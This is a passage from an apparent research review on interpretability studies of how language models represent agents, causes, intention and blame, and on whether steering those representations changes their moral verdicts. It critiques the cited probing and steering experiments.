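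The other result concerns medical triage. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard, and counted how often its replies recognised the danger. The model recognised 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). A probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, meaning a random hazardous case scored higher than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. The researchers then tried to use this information in the hidden states to correct the 79 misses.

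Their best method added the difference between the mean hidden states for detected and missed hazards. At a strength of $\alpha = 1$, it fixed five misses and broke five correct detections. A random direction did about as well, fixing seven and breaking seven. At $\alpha = 10$, their method fixed 19 and broke 4. They did not have the computing time to finish the random control at that strength, but at $\alpha = 5$ the random direction made detection worse overall while theirs improved it. The researchers also found 3,695 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to their usual values for detected hazards changed none of the detections. They also tested a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through named medical concepts. Adjusting its hazard concepts fixed 17 of 85 misses and broke 25 of 47 correct detections, while adjusting random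 concepts fixed 26 and broke 29.

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 points between what the model knows and what it does. That figure is too large, because it subtracts a detection rate from an AUROC, which are different quantities, and because their own improved method of reading the replies raises the detection rate from 45% to 73%. The probe's AUROC may also partly reflect where the messages came from. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient encounters. A probe that detected only a message's source would already reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Probing within each source separately would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from detecting danger. In the sparse autoencoder test, the random features changed nothing either, so that intervention may have been too weak to test anything. The negative result from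 the concept test is more informative, because random changes altered many answers there and the targeted ones did no better.

### A worked example

A model's harsher verdict on harmful acts than on harmful omissions can come from several internal sources, and intervening on each one changes the verdicts differently. In an invented example, a model's log-odds for "acceptable" are −2.0 for a harmful act, −0.5 for a harmful omission, +2.0 for a harmless act and +2.1 for a harmless omission. Because the first two values differ, the model cannot be judging by outcomes alone.

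The model rates the harmful act 1.5 below the harmful omission. Part of that could be a dislike of action in general, and the harmless cases show how large this is, since there the act is only 0.1 below the omission. What remains is the interaction between acting and harming:

$$I = (s_{\text{act, harm}} - s_{\text{om, harm}}) - (s_{\text{act, no harm}} - s_{\text{om, no harm}}) = -1.5 - (-0.1) = -1.4$$

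Dahiya and Blondin used the same formula to check whether two mentions of a name together promoted it more than the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect was no larger than the sum in any model they tested, which ruled out one explanation of the error.

Suppose five researchers each intervene on the model and report success in raising the harmful act's score from −2.0 to −0.6.

| Intervention (invented) | Harmful act | Harmful omission | Harmless act | Harmless omission | Interaction |
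|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +2.1 | −1.4 |
| Weaken agency | −0.6 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| Add general approval | −0.6 | +0.9 | +3.4 | +3.5 | −1.4 |
| Weaken dislike of action words | −0.6 | −0.5 | +3.4 | +2.1 | −1.4 |
| Weaken harm | −0.6 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +2.1 | −0.9 |
| Damage the model | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Weakening a true agency direction removes the extra penalty for harming by acting: the rating of the harmful act rises by about 1.4, and the other three ratings do not change. Weakening a general approval direction raises the rating of the harmless act by as much as that of the harmful one, so the interaction stays at −1.4. Weakening a direction for words such as "push" also leaves the interaction at −1.4, because it raises the ratings of both acts and does not change those of the omissions.

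The last two rows show why the interaction is not enough without the four ratings behind it. If the model encodes less harm, the agent has less to be responsible for, so the interaction shrinks even though the encoding of agency is intact. In that case, the rating of the harmful omission also rises. Damage to the model pulls all the ratings toward zero, so the harmful act becomes more acceptable and the harmless act less so. As a further check, the reverse intervention of strengthening agency in the harmful omission should lower its rating from −0.5 to about −1.9 without changing the rating of the harmless omission.

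Some real experiments produce shifts that go one way regardless of content. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of the shared features on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The consistent direction is evidence, as they argue, that the features control the output. But as in the approval row of the table, the answers moved toward one word without becoming more accurate.

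The difference between the agency row and the approval row could be hard to see in probabilities. General approval adds 1.4 to the log-odds in every case, yet the probability of "acceptable" rises from 12% to 35% for the harmful act and only from 88% to 97% for the harmless one. Someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that the intervention mostly affected harmful acts.

The test also requires scenarios that use the same verbs for harmful and harmless acts, as with the guard who pushes a stranger and the guard who pushes an empty cart. If "kill" appears only in the harmful acts, a model that responds negatively to that word alone will show an interaction of −1.4 without evaluating the act, and weakening the word's direction will produce exactly the results in the agency row.

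## Representations of who acts, who is affected and what causes what

The agency direction in the worked example is invented. To have one, a real model must extract from the text who acted, whom the action affected and what caused the harm. Researchers have looked for this information inside language models, mostly for reasons unrelated to morality.

### Agents and patients

Linguists call the one who performs an action the *agent* and the one affected by it the *patient*. In "John watered the plant", John is the agent and the plant is the patient. "The plant was watered by John" puts the plant first and makes it the grammatical subject, but the roles stay the same. A model that took the first noun for the agent would wrongly blame the stranger in "The stranger was pushed by the guard".

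Grammar doesn't always determine the roles either. Tjuatja, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"*, compare "This author writes easily" with "This passage writes easily". The two sentences have the same structure, but the author does the writing, whereas somebody else writes the passage. A reader needs to know what authors and passages are to tell the roles apart. In "Something writes this author easily", the grammar makes the author the patient, even though the sentence sounds odd.

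Tjuatja and colleagues prompted models to label nouns as agents or patients, both alone and in sentences like these. For 233 nouns without context, they compared the models' preferences with ratings from 19 people. The preferences of text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, correlated with the human ratings at 0.939, almost as high as the 0.968 between two halves of the human group. None of the other BLOOM, GPT-2 and GPT-3 models exceeded 0.65. The weaker models may have scored lower only because they didn't know the linguists' labels. The researchers did not examine hidden states.

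The result still matters for moral scenarios because it shows that a noun can suggest a role before the text describes any event. If "guard" suggests an agent more strongly than "stranger" does, a model could blame the guard without identifying who pushed whom. Tests therefore need to include both the scenario in which the guard pushes the stranger and the same scenario with the roles swapped.

Identifying who acts can also require resolving a pronoun. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but replacing "successful" with "available" makes it refer to George. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) swapped hidden states between the two sentences of such pairs in ALBERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Swapping the states at the changed word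 in early layers switched the model's choice of person. Around layer 9, this effect began to fade and swaps at the two names began to affect the choice. Swaps between sentences that differed only by a synonym had no significant effect.

Yamakoshi and colleagues found that ALBERT moved the relevant information from the end of the sentence to the candidates, and they traced the transfer to a fairly small set of attention heads. Their analysis covers only the minority of sentence pairs that the model got right. The largest ALBERT chose the correct person in both sentences for 31.5% of the pairs, compared with 94.1% for people.

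### Agent neurons and model size

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) asked in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* whether models learn semantic roles just by predicting text. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia articles, the largest with 57 million parameters, not counting its token vectors. They then added a linear layer that answers questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking words in a sentence. They scored the answers with F1, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

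The largest model scored 44.7 with its trained layers frozen, and the same network scored 26.1 with random layers. In both cases, the researchers were still training the token vectors. When they froze those too, except for the vector of one separator token, the advantage of the trained layers shrank from 18.6 points to 3.6. In the two smallest models, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, although one trainable vector may not be enough for such small networks. The layers seem to carry some role information from pretraining, but the 18.6-point gap overstates how much.

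The researchers next looked for role information in individual *neurons*, the numbers that an MLP computes before it writes to the hidden state. They selected neurons whose activity varied with a word's role, set the ones associated with agents to zero, and measured the change in F1 on questions about agents. The table gives the results for two families of existing models, averaged over five runs.

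| Model | Parameters | Agent neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | +0.5 | +0.1 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that small models concentrate information about agents in a few neurons, while larger models spread it out. They warn that a circuit found in a small model may not have the same function in a larger one. The warning is sensible because the effect nearly disappears in the larger model, even though both models are tiny by current standards.

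The explanation is less certain. The method selects at most 20 neurons per layer, and GPT-2 Medium has wider layers than GPT-2 Small, so the method removes a smaller share of the larger model. This can't be the full explanation, because removing neurons associated with *time* lowered GPT-2 Medium's score by 3.9 points and GPT-2 Small's by only 0.5.

A second test seems to me to count against Griffiths and Musolesi's claim, though they treat it as support. They removed whole attention and MLP layers one at a time and counted how many accounted for 80% of the total effect. The number rose from 11.3 of 24 in GPT-2 Small to 21.3 of 48 in GPT-2 Medium. But as a share of all layers it fell slightly, from 47% to 44%, so the effect was, if anything, a little more concentrated in the larger model.

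Their own four models add little evidence. Removing agent neurons from the largest one raised its score on agent questions by 14.4 points. They attribute this increase to interference between neurons, but the figure comes from a single training run, and the score before the removal was only about 10.

All of these scores also depend on a question-answering layer that the researchers added and trained. When a score drops, the neurons mattered to that layer, but the model's own next-word prediction might not depend on them.

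### Moving words between roles in GPT-OSS

If role information is spread over many neurons, an edit has to change many numbers at once. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) made such edits in GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and measured their effect on what the model itself wrote.

Their starting point is the *binding problem*. If a hidden state were just the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be identical inside the model. Something has to tie each word to its position. McCoy and colleagues propose that hidden states approximately follow the formula

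$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for a word (the *filler*) and $r_i$ is a vector for its position (the *role*). The tensor product $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, so "cats as subject" and "cats as object" have different encodings even though they share a word. $W$ and $b$ turn the sum into a vector the same size as the model's hidden states. The researchers fit all these quantities to those hidden states.

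The formula was tested by replacing GPT-OSS's hidden states with the formula's output, at every layer and for every part of the prompt that varied. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task. The formula therefore keeps nearly all the information these tasks require, although the network may build its hidden states differently.

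The formula also makes precise edits possible. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers can move the adjective to the subject:

$$h' = h - \mathrm{enc}(\text{polite as object adjective}) + \mathrm{enc}(\text{polite as subject adjective})$$

GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, the edit worked in 98.0% of trials for adjectives, 89.2% for prepositional phrases and 95.8% for relative clauses. Moving a relative clause can require a different verb form ("who recommends" instead of "who recommend"), so the model had to recompute the grammar as well as reorder words. Across 31 kinds of edit in all six tasks, with 100 trials each, the average success rate was 90.3%.

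The formula usually still worked for combinations left out when fitting it, such as a noun that had never been the subject. This suggests that the model combines words and roles by a general scheme rather than storing each pair separately. Changing the hidden states only at the edited word was almost enough to replace one word with another, but much less effective for moving a word to a new role. Information about structure is spread across many tokens, so an experiment that edits only the verb or only the last token could easily fail to change the agent.

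These roles are grammatical, though. The sentence tasks, including the one that turned sentences into the passive, used only active sentences as input. The subject was therefore always also the most agent-like participant, and the edits cannot separate the two. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues examined the hidden state at the full stop after a sentence in seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B. For sentences with varied structure, word positions described that state better than grammatical roles did. Repeating the edits on passive sentences would show whether GPT-OSS also encodes agents in a form that doesn't depend on word order.

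### The direction of causation

Whether the guard pushed the stranger and whether the push caused the death are separate questions. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested whether models encode which of two things causes the other, and whether their answers reflect what they encode.

Ding and Zhang used CLADDER, a benchmark of short stories with stipulated causal facts followed by yes-or-no questions. Some of the stories contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They paired each question with a counterfactual version that swaps cause and effect, so that "Does $c$ cause $e$?" becomes "Does $e$ cause $c$?" They trained a linear probe on hidden states from commonsense stories, froze it, and tested it on 80 items that contradicted common sense.

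The probe recovered the direction the story supported in at least 96.9% of cases in each of nine instruction-tuned models. The models were seven sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. A control probe trained on arbitrary labels reached 64% to 69%. The models' yes-or-no answers were right in 35.0% to 52.5% of cases, roughly 50 points lower than the main probe. Ding and Zhang interpret this gap as knowledge that the models fail to express because their answers rely on common sense instead.

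The scores don't fit that interpretation very well. A model that followed common sense would be wrong on nearly every item that contradicts it, but in one run Qwen2.5-7B got 50.0% of those items right. It got only 53.7% of the commonsense items right, so it was close to guessing on both. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered "Yes" to all 80 items and scored 47.5%, the share for which "Yes" was correct. A fixed bias toward "Yes" explains the low score, at least for those two models.

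The probe's high score may also come from recognising how a question is phrased, because Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label for causal direction partly coincides with the question's format. When they trained a probe on one of five wordings and tested it on the others, average accuracy fell to 67.2%, and for some combinations it was at chance.

The researchers therefore base their claim about encoding on a more careful set of items, which separate direct causation from mere correlation and from a common cause. On 24 items of each of six types, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B was right every time, but so were the model's own answers. The best evidence that the hidden states encode causal structure thus comes from questions that the model answers correctly anyway. In one variation, the researchers left two related types of item out of the probe's training. The probe's accuracy on one of these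 types fell to 8.3%, while the model still answered all items of that type correctly.

To tell a means from a side effect, as a moral evaluation would need to, a model must distinguish direct causation (the harm causes the rescue) from a common cause (the act causes both). Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B made this distinction here, although the test items used short templates instead of stories about people. The distinction is easy to get wrong, and in an earlier wording the probe classified all 20 common-cause items as direct causation.

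The answer format greatly affects how accurately a model answers causal questions. On items that contradicted common sense, Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% when asked whether $c$ caused $e$, and 98.8% when it had to choose between "$c \rightarrow e$" and "$e \rightarrow c$". Accuracy stayed below 40% when the options were labelled A for "Yes, $c$ causes $e$" and B for "No, $c$ does not cause $e$". The model can evidently use the causal information in its output when the question presents both causal directions as options. A researcher who asks only "Did the guard cause the death?" might wrongly conclude that the model lacks this information.

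### Whether the model uses the causal direction

Ding and Zhang also tried to change the encoding. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, they removed the main direction along which the hidden states of paired questions differ. Over 30 commonsense pairs, the difference between the model's next-word probabilities for the two questions shrank by 96.3%. Removing a sham direction, built the same way from stories about nonsense words, shrank it by 31.7%, and removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%.

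The direction clearly matters more than the controls, but the test is partly circular. It removes the main difference between paired questions just before the model produces its output, and the outputs then differ less. This would happen whether the direction encoded causation, word order or a preference for "Yes". The sham direction only partly controls for word order, because nonsense words may lead the model to process the question differently.

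Setting the hidden state's value along the direction to levels typical of commonsense items did not correct the answers, and accuracy changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. The researchers describe this as a null result from a small sample. The evidence is weaker than that, because commonsense items include both "Yes" and "No" answers, so moving every item to the same level gives no reason to expect more correct ones. A better test would move each item toward the value of its own counterfactual partner and check whether the answer flips.

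Replacing the entire hidden state had a larger effect. For 42 items that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, Ding and Zhang replaced the last token's state with the one from a commonsense item that the model got right. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 when the state came from a random item. But they copied the state after the last layer, where only the readout remains, so the model must give the other item's answer regardless of the story it was given. The 24 corrections are therefore cases where that answer happened to be right, not evidence that the model used causal information from the other item.

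### From roles to moral verdicts

These studies cover sentence roles, pronouns and causal questions, but none of them measures a moral verdict. A model could encode all of this information without using it to judge anyone.

The missing experiment would change the model's internal representation of an agent or a cause and measure the effect on the verdict. A researcher could use edits like those of McCoy and colleagues to swap the two people's roles in the model's representation of "The guard pushed the stranger off the bridge" without changing the text. The blame should then move to the stranger if the verdict depends on the act, and stay with the guard if it depends on the outcome.

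Text matching is harder to rule out. Editing the hidden states to swap grammatical subject and object may make them resemble those for "The stranger pushed the guard". A model that has learned to disapprove of whoever is named before "pushed" would then also shift the blame. Passive sentences can test this explanation because the agent comes after the verb. If edits fitted on active sentences also shifted the blame correctly in "The stranger was pushed by the guard", word order could not explain the result.

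Editing the causal encoding would require a different prediction. Suppose the guard pushes the stranger, and the researcher weakens whatever encodes that the push caused the fall. A model that evaluates acts might still condemn the guard, because trying to kill someone is wrong even when the attempt fails. The verdict would then depend on the guard's intent as well as on what the guard caused.

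## Intention, duty and control in judgments of responsibility and blame

A guard who stumbles into a stranger and knocks him off a bridge causes the same fall as a guard who pushes him, but most people would blame the guard who pushed far more. *Attribution theory*, a branch of social psychology, studies how people explain events and how they go from deciding that someone caused an event to blaming him for it. In 2026, researchers searched the hidden states of five language models for the factors behind that step.

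### Cause, responsibility and blame

*An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (Weiner, 1985) sorts perceived causes by locus (whether the cause lies in the person or the situation), stability and controllability. If a student fails an exam, laziness and lack of talent are both causes within the student, but the student could have controlled only the laziness. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) summarises how Weiner later applied this to responsibility. An observer first decides whether the cause lies in the person, then whether the person could control it, and then whether there were mitigating circumstances.

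In Shaver's (1985) account, an observer can blame someone for an outcome only if human agency was involved in causing it. The observer then considers whether the agent foresaw the outcome, intended it and acted without coercion. A responsible agent may still avoid blame if they have a justification or an excuse. For example, a driver who swerves to avoid a child and hits a shop window is responsible for the broken glass, but few people would blame her.

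Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, drop the term "responsibility" because researchers have used it to mean causality, foreknowledge, obligation and even blame itself. In their model, an observer notices that something bad happened, establishes that an agent caused it, and decides whether the agent did so intentionally. If the agent acted intentionally, the observer considers the agent's reasons. A schoolboy who hits another boy to protect his sister gets less blame than one who wants to start a fight. If the agent did not act intentionally, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the outcome and whether the agent could have. People are also blamed for omissions in this way. When a pit bull bites a child in a park, its owner is blamed because he should have used a leash and was able to.

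*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) distinguishes blame, which is directed at a person, from judgments of wrongness, which are directed at an action. Most questions in research on moral dilemmas are about whether an act is acceptable, which is closer to wrongness, so results about blame don't automatically apply to judgments of acceptability.

### The social attribution benchmark

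In one scenario from the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, a general orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings during an artillery exercise and lets a platoon leader choose which. The platoon leader and the soldier under him know that workers are cleaning inside building A, but the general doesn't. The platoon leader orders a strike on A, and the strike injures the workers. The benchmark includes two questions about each of the three men, one about how responsible he is and one about how much to blame him. The answer options are "no", "low", "medium" and "high".

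All three contributed to the same injuries, so a model that used only the outcome would have no basis for treating them differently. Yu and colleagues use five yes-or-no dimensions to describe how agents differ. The last column of the table applies their definitions to the artillery case.

| Dimension | What it means for the agent | Artillery example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Performed the action deliberately | The platoon leader deliberately chose building A |
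| Voluntariness | Acted without coercion, orders or strong pressure | The soldier was following an order |
| Foreknowledge | Knew of the outcome or should have foreseen it | The general did not know about the workers |
| Controllability | Had the practical means to prevent the outcome | The platoon leader could have chosen building B |
| Obligation | Had a duty to prevent the harm | A commander has a duty of care when ordering a strike |

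The benchmark has 7,639 questions in Chinese and English. Of these, 4,776 come from controlled stories like this one, and the other 2,863 come from rewritten posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Two social psychologists answered every question independently, without seeing the dimension labels. They agreed on 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions, and the researchers dropped the rest, so the benchmark leans toward clear cases.

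Of the 32 models that Yu and colleagues tested, Grok-4.3 agreed with the experts most often, on 58.00% of questions. Its rankings of the agents within a story correlated with the experts' rankings at 0.627. The researchers also wrote a simple rule based on attribution theory and gave it the correct dimension labels instead of the story. On blame, the rule matched the experts 46.91% of the time, and its rankings correlated with theirs at 0.368, compared with 0.702 for Grok-4.3. Either the rule combines the five dimensions badly, or the experts also considered things outside them.

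### Reading the five dimensions

Yu and colleagues ran their experiments on hidden states with Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. Each model first reasoned about the scenario in writing and then gave one of the four answers. The researchers recorded the hidden state just before that answer and trained a linear probe for each dimension at each layer.

The controlled stories cover eight types of event, including traffic accidents, food allergies, drownings and military strikes. In each round, the researchers trained the probes on seven types and tested them on the eighth. A probe that had learned only to associate shells and generals with certain labels would fail on a story about a food allergy. The Reddit stories had no such types, so the researchers split them at random. The reported results combine both kinds of test.

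The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing scores 50%. Scores for intention and obligation reached almost 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models. Foreknowledge was harder to read, especially in the two smallest models, and scores for voluntariness and controllability varied more between models. Scores generally rose from the early to the middle layers and stayed high after that.

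Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, so the real probes' scores don't come merely from fitting many weights. At most layers of the three larger models, the real probes also beat a classifier based on short character sequences in the scenario. But this classifier received only the scenario text. A fairer baseline would also have received the question and the reasoning that the model had written before the probe read its state. In the artillery case, the scenario text is the same for all three men and only the question specifies which one to judge, so a classifier without the question has to give the general and the soldier the same label.

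Obligation is also confounded with the agent's role in the controlled stories. No version of the story gives the duty to supervise to the child instead of the parent. The probe may therefore detect who is in charge rather than who has a duty. The two are closely related but can differ, for example if the supervisor is on holiday when the accident happens.

Qwen3-8B's hidden states distinguish accidents from deliberate acts, but the model often seems to fail to adjust its blame correctly for accidents. Across four ways of prompting it, the model agreed with the experts on 47.68% of blame questions when the agent had acted deliberately, but on only 27.21% when the agent had not. Guessing among four answers would give 25%. The two groups of questions also differ in other ways, so intention may not explain the whole gap.

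### What a passed test means

To test whether the dimensions affect judgments, Yu and colleagues turned the probes into steering directions. Scenarios that differ in one dimension often differ in others too, so a probe for intention may partly detect foreknowledge. The researchers therefore *residualised* each probe's weights, subtracting the part that a combination of the other probes' weights could reproduce. They scaled what remained to length 1, and added or subtracted 8 times this vector when the model was about to answer.

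All the stories end badly, so more of any dimension should mean more responsibility and blame, and less should mean less. With the answers numbered from 0 for "no" to 3 for "high", the researchers computed

$$\Delta = \eta\,\big(r_{\text{steered}} - r_{\text{comparison}}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is +1 when they strengthened the dimension and −1 when they weakened it. A positive $\Delta$ means that the answer moved the way attribution theory predicts. If the model originally answered "low" or "medium", both pushes had to succeed. If it answered "no", only the upward push counted, and if it answered "high", only the downward one.

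They compared the model's answer after a push along the direction for a dimension such as intention with its original answer, its answer after a push in a random direction, and its answer after a push along a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. A tie counted as a failure, so if a push along the intention direction raised "medium" to "high" but a random push did the same, the question failed that comparison. A combination of model, task, dimension and layer passed if significantly more than half of the questions succeeded in each comparison ($p < 0.01$).

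The test requires a large effect, because most answers have to change by at least a full step. An edit that reliably changed 40% of them would fail, so a failure is weak evidence that a dimension has no influence. However, the $p$-values are somewhat too low, because the test treats every question as independent when many concern the same story.

Five models, five dimensions and two tasks give 50 combinations at each depth. Of these, 6 passed at 20% of the network's depth, 33 at 60% and 9 at the last layer. Intention and obligation passed in all five models on both tasks at 60% and 80% depth. They account for 20 of the 33 passes at 60% depth, where the other three dimensions passed in 13 of their 30 combinations. Foreknowledge had significant effects on both tasks in the Llama models but only on responsibility in the Qwen models. Controllability had the fewest passes.

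The low count at the last layer is consistent with the model needing several more layers to turn a changed state into a changed judgment. The passes at that layer are weak evidence about moral evaluation, because steering there has nearly the same effect in every scenario.

### Severity as an alternative explanation

A direction that makes answers harsher in general could also pass these tests. The researchers read the hidden state after the model has finished reasoning, just before it writes "high" or "low", so the state must contain information about that answer. Because agents who act deliberately tend to get harsher answers, a probe for intention can partly rely on how harsh the coming answer is. Steering along the probe's direction would then make answers harsher directly.

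Residualising reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose that each probe's weights are the sum of a component specific to its dimension and a severity component shared by all the probes, and that these components are equally long and at right angles to each other. The dot product of the scaled direction with the severity direction is then 0.71 before residualising and 0.18 afterwards, so a push of length 8 would still move the state by about 1.5 toward severity. The real components are surely less tidy, but the calculation shows why subtracting four other probes isn't enough. The researchers could also train a probe for the model's own answer and subtract that.

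The results from the smallest models make a pass harder to interpret as evidence of how a model normally judges. Both DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B passed the tests for intention and obligation at 60% and 80% depth. But with written reasoning, their blame rankings correlated with the experts' at only 0.010 and 0.011, compared with 0.518 for Qwen3-8B. If ordinary differences in intention between agents affected these models' answers much, their rankings should follow the experts' at least a little. A push of length 8 may be larger than any difference that real scenarios produce. Yu and colleagues point out that the same length can be a large change in one model and a small one in another.

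The benchmark contains only scenarios with bad outcomes. Harmless scenarios, such as the guard pushing an empty cart, could distinguish an effect of intention from a general shift toward harsher judgments.

In the model of blame by Malle and colleagues, duty and the ability to prevent harm matter mainly for unintentional outcomes. A stronger duty should therefore increase blame much more for a supervisor who overlooked a hazard than for someone who injured a colleague on purpose. This prediction could serve as another check, but Yu and colleagues tested whether judgments moved in the expected direction overall, not whether the effect of one dimension depended on another.

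### Deliberate acts and intended harm

"Intention" in this benchmark means that the agent performed the action deliberately, not that the agent wanted the harm. Yu and colleagues defined it this way so that they could vary deliberate action and foreknowledge separately.

The five labels leave out the difference between means and side effects. Suppose the platoon leader picks building A because it is the easier target, and foresees the injuries as a side effect. In another version, he picks A because he wants to hurt the workers. Most people would judge him much more harshly in the second version, but all five labels stay the same. In both versions he acts deliberately and freely, knows about the workers, could choose B, and has the same duty.

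The classic trolley cases show the same limitation. The bystander who pulls the lever and the one who pushes the stranger both act deliberately and voluntarily, foresee the death and could avoid causing it. They also have the same duties toward the person who dies, unless one assumes a moral theory that treats the cases differently. A model that based its verdict only on the five dimensions would therefore judge the two alike. The benchmark also has no dimension for the agent's reasons, although a sacrificial dilemma is hard because the agent acts to save five people.

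The researchers also did not train a probe for causal contribution, because they treated the stories' descriptions of who did what as context. People who act deliberately in these stories may also contribute most to the outcome, so the intention direction could partly encode who caused the harm. Residualising can't remove that part, because it only subtracts what the other four probes detect.

For the same reason, the results don't show how models treat acts and omissions. The stories about supervisors and parents include people who are to blame for what they failed to prevent, but the labels don't record whether an agent acted or failed to act. A direct test would have to vary whether the agent acted while keeping the agent's knowledge, duty and control the same.

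### Before the written reasoning

Another concern is that a probe may only be picking up the model's own summary of the case. This could happen if the probe reads foreknowledge and voluntariness from the hidden state right after the model has written that the soldier knew about the workers but had to obey. Yu and colleagues checked for this by training probes on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

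The dimensions were at least as easy to read at the end of the prompt, where balanced accuracy averaged 73.8% over all models, dimensions and layers, compared with 71.1% just before the answer. Four of the five models scored higher at the earlier position, but in Qwen3-8B, voluntariness, foreknowledge and controllability became easier to read after the reasoning. So the probes don't generally depend on stated conclusions. Either the model has already computed something about the agent by the end of the prompt, or the wording contains information that the text baseline missed.

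Steering worked less consistently at the earlier position, the last prompt token, where the researchers edited the hidden state and then let the model write its reasoning and answer as usual. Some combinations of model, dimension and layer still passed, mainly in the middle layers and especially in the Llama models, but they were scattered. The robust result for intention and obligation in all five models therefore applies only to edits made just before the answer.

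This result may be weaker because the edit affects only one token, and while the model writes its reasoning, its attention heads can still retrieve the unedited information from the scenario. If the scenario says that the platoon leader knew about the workers, the model can repeat that fact despite the edit at the last token. An edit at every token that mentions the agent would be a stronger test. McCoy and colleagues similarly found that moving a word to a new grammatical role required edits at many tokens. Alternatively, the late edits may succeed because they act on the choice of answer and bypass the evaluation. Examining the reasoning that the model writes after an early edit could help decide between these explanations. If strengthening intention has the expected effect, the model should start to describe an accident as deliberate.

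### Side effects and the Knobe effect

People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful, even when the agent foresaw it and didn't care about it in both cases. The philosopher Joshua Knobe published this finding, now called the *Knobe effect*, in 2003. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested whether language models do the same and where in the network the difference arises.

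Raimondi and colleagues gave language models 80 scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one scenario, a man called Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows that it will kill babies and doesn't care. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally. They collected 283 ratings per scenario from the pretrained and the fine-tuned version of each model.

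| Model | Pretrained: harm / help | Gap | Fine-tuned: harm / help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 / 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 / 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 / 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 / 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 / 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 / 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 / 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 / 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 / 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 / 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 / 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 / 3.76 | 6.07 |

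For comparison, 22 people who had rated 20 of the scenarios in an earlier study gave 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help, a gap of 3.15. All the fine-tuned models show the effect, while the pretrained ones show little or none. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias. Cheung and colleagues similarly found that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed omission bias and the pretrained version did not.

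A simpler explanation may be that the pretrained models continue the text with a plausible number and barely use the scenario, which would fit the narrow range of their ratings (3.5 to 5.6). Fine-tuning might then have revealed the difference between harm and help only by teaching the models to answer the question. Scenarios with obvious answers would test this. If the pretrained models give similar ratings to a planned murder and a sneeze, the absence of a Knobe effect in their ratings is not informative.

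To locate the effect, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the last token for harmful and for helpful scenarios and subtracted one average from the other. The differences were concentrated in the middle and late layers of the fine-tuned models and were small in every layer of the pretrained models. But the model computes its rating at the last token. Because the fine-tuned models rate harm and help differently and the pretrained models rate them similarly, some of this pattern would appear whatever caused the ratings to differ.

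Raimondi and colleagues tested this more directly with patching. They replaced the entire hidden state after one layer of the fine-tuned model with the pretrained model's state on the same scenario, then ran the remaining fine-tuned layers. They repeated this for every layer. At the best layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B.

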